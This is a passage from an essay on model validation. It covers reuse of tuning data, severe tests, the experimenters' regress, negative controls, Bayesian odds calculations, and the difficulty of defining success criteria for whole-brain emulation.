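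The safeguard is stronger if the people who draw up the list gain nothing from the model's success, because they then have no reason to tailor the list to the model. A list written before the model exists also can't depend on how the model turned out. The list may still omit a behavior that someone else cares about.

### Tuning and testing on the same data

Nobody knows exactly how much aerosols, small particles in the atmosphere, cool the Earth. Climate scientists therefore adjust the size of this effect until their models match past temperatures. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl 2013) quotes several climate scientists who think that a match obtained this way gives no reason for confidence in the model, and some who suspect circular reasoning.

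Strictly speaking, the reasoning is not circular. Karl Popper thought it was suspiciously close to circular to explain a fact with a theory when that fact is the only reason to believe the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) replies that the fact is evidence for the theory, but the theory only explains the fact and is not evidence for it. A match obtained by tuning may still be very weak evidence, and philosophers disagree about how weak.

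The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to set a theory's adjustable parameters support the resulting version over the theory's other versions, but do not support the general theory (*Error, tests and theory confirmation*, 2010). Steele and Werndl illustrate Worrall's rule in *Model-Selection Theory* (2016) with the occasional backward motion of the planets across the sky. Astronomers adjusted Ptolemy's Earth-centered theory to reproduce this motion, so it was poor evidence for the theory. The motion does support Copernicus's theory, because it follows from the theory's basic geometry.

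The rule concerns how a theorist used the data, not when they were collected. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall 2006) discusses the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before Einstein explained it. Einstein did not use the shift to construct general relativity, so it could support the theory.

Measurements of O'Hagan's machine at efforts from 0.1 to 2 set the slope of the model that omits friction at 0.605. On Worrall's view, these measurements support 0.605 over other slopes if the model is right, but they provide no evidence that it is right.

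Steele and Werndl reject this as a general rule. On their Bayesian approach, data favor whichever model made them more probable. A model M with an adjustable parameter has many versions, M₁, M₂ and so on, and the probability it gives to the data is an average over all of them:

P(data | M) = P(data | M₁) P(M₁ | M) + P(data | M₂) P(M₂ | M) + …

Here P(M₁ | M) is the probability of the first version before the data arrive, assuming that M is right. Suppose that one model omits a mechanism and another includes it, and that each has a parameter with four equally likely values. These are the probabilities that the versions give to the observed data:

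| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism omitted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mechanism included | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

After tuning, both models fit equally well, each giving the data a probability of 0.4. But the simpler model's average is twice as high, so a researcher who began undecided should now give it a probability of 67%. The researcher has used the same data to choose the parameter value and as evidence for the simpler model.

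Climate scientists do this, as Steele and Werndl point out. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared two sets of models of the past 250 years of warming. One set included both human and natural influences on the climate, and the other omitted the natural ones. Harvey and Kaufmann let the aerosol effect and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide vary in both sets. The models that matched the temperatures best all included natural influences. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same temperatures to halve the range of likely aerosol effects. So data used for tuning can show that an omission matters, if no amount of tuning makes up for it.

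Worrall would say that some of the temperatures were enough to set the parameters, and that only the rest supported one set of models over the other. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way discards information about the parameters. They do describe a special case in which Worrall's rule holds. Take two models without any random error:

z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f.

Three measurements determine the three unknown numbers in each model, and both models fit the three in the example perfectly. For a fourth measurement, at x = 3 and y = 4, the first model predicts 10 and the second about 11.1. A result of 10 would refute the second model. If the first three measurements were equally probable under both models, only the fourth, which was not used to fit them, distinguishes the two.

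Worrall also objects that Bayesian probabilities are too subjective, and the table shows why that concern is reasonable. If the modeler had given value 4 a probability of 70% and the other values 10% each, the average for the model without the mechanism would have been 0.08, and the same data would have counted slightly against that model.

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, proposes a different criterion. Data support a hypothesis only if such a good fit would have been improbable if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets this condition severe. Her example is a dent someone made in her 1976 Camaro. She looked for a nearby car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver back into the Camaro again. The fin fit perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence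 against him, but the test was still severe because the wrong car would almost certainly not have fit. By contrast, a researcher who searches twenty unrelated factors for a correlation will find an apparently significant one more than half the time, so finding one is not a severe test.

These views often agree about whether a match shows that an omitted detail is irrelevant. When a model's parameters can compensate for an omission, as in the heart-cell model that Lei and colleagues tested, tuning will produce a good match whether or not the omission matters. Worrall gives this match no weight because the modeler used the data to get it, and Mayo gives it none because the test was not severe. For Steele and Werndl, the data barely favor either hypothesis, because they were about equally probable whether or not the omission matters. Held-out tests avoid much of the dispute, and so does cross-validation,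 in which a modeler repeatedly fits part of the data and predicts the rest. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, accept that cross-validation preserves part of the usual intuition against reusing data. But neither method helps if the omitted mechanism behaves the same way in all the data, because setting some data aside adds no new conditions.

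### Trusting a test because favored models pass it

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in experimental physics and called it the experimenters' regress. As Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome.

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to detect about seven signals a day from the vibrations of a large aluminum bar. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticized all six, and his own critics found fault with five of them. To decide whose detector worked, physicists needed to know whether waves of that strength reach the Earth, but they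 had built the detectors to find that out. In interviews, they told Collins that they also considered factors such as an experimenter's reputation, university and nationality. Feiten notes that a scientific criterion may still have been available.

Some critics tried to calibrate their detectors with electrostatic pulses, and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. The critics' detectors appeared to be at least as sensitive as Weber's. Collins argues that this need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that a pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. Another researcher did point out that a pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a wave acts on all of it.

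Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that Allan Franklin defends calibration as a way to check results independently of how physicists interpret them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics. Collins's earlier study of a type of laser supports this, since nobody there doubted whether a given laser was working. Collins denies having said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin and Collins therefore disagree mostly about how often calibration can settle a dispute without further agreement about what the stand-in signal represents.

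Researchers can calibrate a test of models with a negative control, a model they already know is wrong. The digital sphinx was a negative control for the test of realistic walking, and untrained networks were negative controls for tests that use flexible alignment maps. Researchers didn't have to know how the real system works in either case. Recognizing that a particular model is wrong usually takes much less knowledge than recognizing the right one, and if a model known to be wrong passes the test, the test is too easy.

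Collins's point about the pulses applies here too. A test that rejects an obviously wrong model may accept one with a subtler fault, so researchers need negative controls that resemble the mistakes they worry about.

Experimenters can also test an omitted mechanism directly, as Shiu and colleagues did when they disrupted neuropeptide signaling in live flies. Their result doesn't depend on the brain model. Such experiments answer both the general objection and the worry about favored models for any mechanism that researchers can identify and manipulate, because they don't have to know beforehand whether the mechanism matters.

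The manipulation itself may not do what the experimenter intends. For example, a drug meant to block one channel may affect others. One way to check is to use a second method with different weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two instruments that work on quite different physical principles produced the same pattern of dots by mistake. Likewise, if a drug and a mutation disable the same channel and have the same effect on behavior, a side effect is less likely to explain it.

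### How much a passed test should change an opinion

Mayo's requirement that a false hypothesis would probably fail the test can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a researcher has no idea whether an omission matters over some range, and considers both possibilities equally likely. After the model passes a test, Bayes's theorem gives

odds after = odds before × P(pass | omission does not matter) / P(pass | omission matters),

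where the odds are those that the omission does not matter. Even odds are 1. Two tests could then have quite different results:

| Chance of passing if the omission does not matter | Chance of passing if it matters | Probability that it does not matter, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |

Passing the second test multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises even odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. Passing the first test multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred passes would leave them unchanged. A good model is more likely to pass the first test than the second, so a high pass rate doesn't show that a test is useful.

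Passing a second test like the one in the bottom row would raise the probability that the omission is harmless from 82% to 95%, if the two results are independent once we know whether the omission matters. Repeating the same test under the same conditions would add much less. The starting probability also matters, so a researcher who initially gave the omission a 10% chance of being harmless would reach only 33% after one pass.

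This calculation answers much of the original objection. To judge a test, the researcher has to estimate the result if the mechanism matters and the result if it doesn't, but does not have to know whether it matters. Someone with no opinion about whether air pressure affects boiling can still work out that boiling a kettle at the coast will give the same result either way.

As far as possible, the estimates should come from models known to be wrong. Barlas's three flawed models of an epidemic all passed the ordinary comparisons, so passing those is very weak evidence that a model is right. The sugar test on Shiu and colleagues' fly model sharply distinguishes the measured connection strengths from a random shuffle of them, but results from the shuffled networks don't show how well the test would detect a missing neuropeptide.

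### A person has no agreed list of behaviors

In all these examples, somebody could say what the model was supposed to reproduce, but this is much harder for the emulation of a person. A 2009 dispute between two researchers who simulate brains showed how little agreement there was even about animals. When Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, called it a scam. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked how anyone could tell that Markram's own project was different, since anybody can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain. Seung thought Blue Brain lacked "a well-defined criterion for judging success".

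Seung considers a version of the Turing test in which a simulation has to pass for a specific individual, but he thinks such a test becomes useful only when the simulation is already close to the real thing. Until then, researchers need another way to tell whether they are making progress. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain emulation still has no standard evaluation criteria, and they ask for tests that include behavior in a body and responses to controlled interventions.

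Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest what such tests might look like. Some would compare the activity of neurons, including how often they fire and how closely they synchronize. Others would come from psychology, such as the N-back test, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current one matches the letter a certain number of steps earlier. There would also be questions about the person's private memories and field of expertise. The aim is for the emulation to score the same as the original even where the original scores badly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

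Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no universal set of tests exists. Nobody knows which tests are strictly necessary, which ones overlap, or how close the scores have to be. They expect any consensus to depend partly on public debate and on the moral norms of the time. They regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. Uploading could also change someone's personality, needs and goals, so an emulation might fail a test because of its new circumstances even if no important mechanism is missing. They recommend testing as soon as possible after the upload.

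This would make the results less informative. Suppose the change of circumstances lowers a good emulation's chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.5, while a bad emulation's chance stays at 0.2. If the probability that the emulation is good starts at 50%, a pass then raises it to only 71%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes the role of values explicit in *Faithful simulation* (2016). He asks how one could instruct a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run a simulation of it that isn't insane. The simulation cannot be perfect because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two runs diverge. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. Yudkowsky calls a simulation adequate if using it in place of the original yields nearly the same expected value, and he describes this definition as "value-laden".

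Appealing to the brain's function still requires a value judgment. As Yudkowsky points out, a brain's activity also determines whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even. A simulation would probably get this wrong about half the time, and nobody would mind, but they would mind if it lost the original's kindness, because people value kindness.

This part of the objection survives the replies, although it is not really about circularity. Once people agree that kindness counts and how to measure it, they can test whether an omitted mechanism affects it. But two people may accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the emulation succeeded, because one thinks a subjective sense of self has to continue and the other cares only about abilities and memories. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, says that the criteria for success depend heavily on such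 assumptions about the nature of the mind. If people with no stake in the model drew up the list, modelers could not tailor it, but those people would still have to choose what to include.

### Differences that nobody knows to look for

Yudkowsky's main example of a dangerous error is a tiny systematic mistake in simulating serotonin, one of the brain's signaling chemicals, that turns the simulated person into a psychopath. Checking each part separately might not reveal it. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses, and a test accepts any synapse whose output is within 1% of the correct amount. If each synapse is off by 1% in a random direction, they all pass, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.01%. If they all release 1% too much, they still pass, but the total is off by 1%, a hundred times more.

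Many small omissions can add up in a similar way. Linssen and Koene cite genetic studies of more than 200,000 people that found hundreds of locations in the genome associated with intelligence, each accounting for a tiny part of the differences between people. A cognitive test would have little chance of detecting that an emulation lacked any one of these effects, but could well detect that it lacked all of them. Some processes, such as the control of local blood flow in the brain, may also affect behavior in ways that are very hard to detect without a test designed for them, and to design that test, someone first has to suspect that the process matters.

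Testing the whole brain would catch more errors than testing its parts, but it may be morally wrong. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that checked its method by running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each might be creating and killing millions of people. He would prefer to check neurons and synapses in pieces no larger than, say, two interacting columns of cortex. Testing only small pieces makes it more important that those tests miss no systematic error.

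In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed another approach. A second system, as capable as the one that builds the simulation, would try to tell the simulation from the original by their inputs and outputs. Nobody would have to list the important differences in advance, because the second system would learn to find them. Christiano thought that a powerful system could probably do this if the difference were really important, but expected Yudkowsky to consider it far too hard to rely on. The approach would improve on a fixed list, but the second system would still be limited to the inputs and conditions available to it, so it could miss a fault that appears only after years of stress or under a drug that nobody has tried.

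The possibility of unknown mechanisms also weakens the odds calculation. Mayo insists that the alternative to a hypothesis must include every way the hypothesis could be false. Measurements of starlight during the 1919 solar eclipse were closer to Einstein's prediction than to Newton's, but they severely tested only one part of general relativity. Similarly, the 0.2 probability that a bad model passes has to be an average over every way the omission could matter. Suppose the researcher got this figure from known kinds of error, but half of the probability that the omission matters belongs to kinds nobody has thought of, which the test would miss. In those cases, a bad model would pass as often as a good one, 0.9 of the time. The average is then 0.55 instead of 0.2, and a pass raises the probability that the omission doesn't matter from 50% to 62%, not 82%.

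Nobody can say how much probability to assign to unknown mechanisms, so the 62% is only an illustration. Steele and Werndl see the same difficulty in climate science when scientists ask how well data support a model against all possible alternatives instead of one stated rival. Whether an omission matters at all is usually a question about all possible alternatives too.

Nobody can manipulate an unknown variable on purpose, but it may vary anyway, as the kettle's molecules did. Testing a brain model against many individuals of different ages and states of health will probably vary some mechanisms the researchers don't know about. If the match holds, those mechanisms are less likely to matter over the range they covered. But the researchers can't tell how wide that range was without knowing what the mechanisms are. If an unknown chemical is at the same level in every healthy adult, testing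 more healthy adults won't show whether it matters.

Researchers can also record more detail than they expect to need. Zanichelli and colleagues note that it is hard to decide which data to collect without knowing which details matter. This is the circularity objection in practice. With the comprehensive data they hope to collect from small animals, a modeler could build a detailed model, remove one kind of detail at a time, and see which predictions get worse. The modeler would not need to know beforehand which details are important, but could test only the recorded ones. If the scans missed a molecule that matters, the first sign may be a prediction that fails in some animals for no apparent reason.
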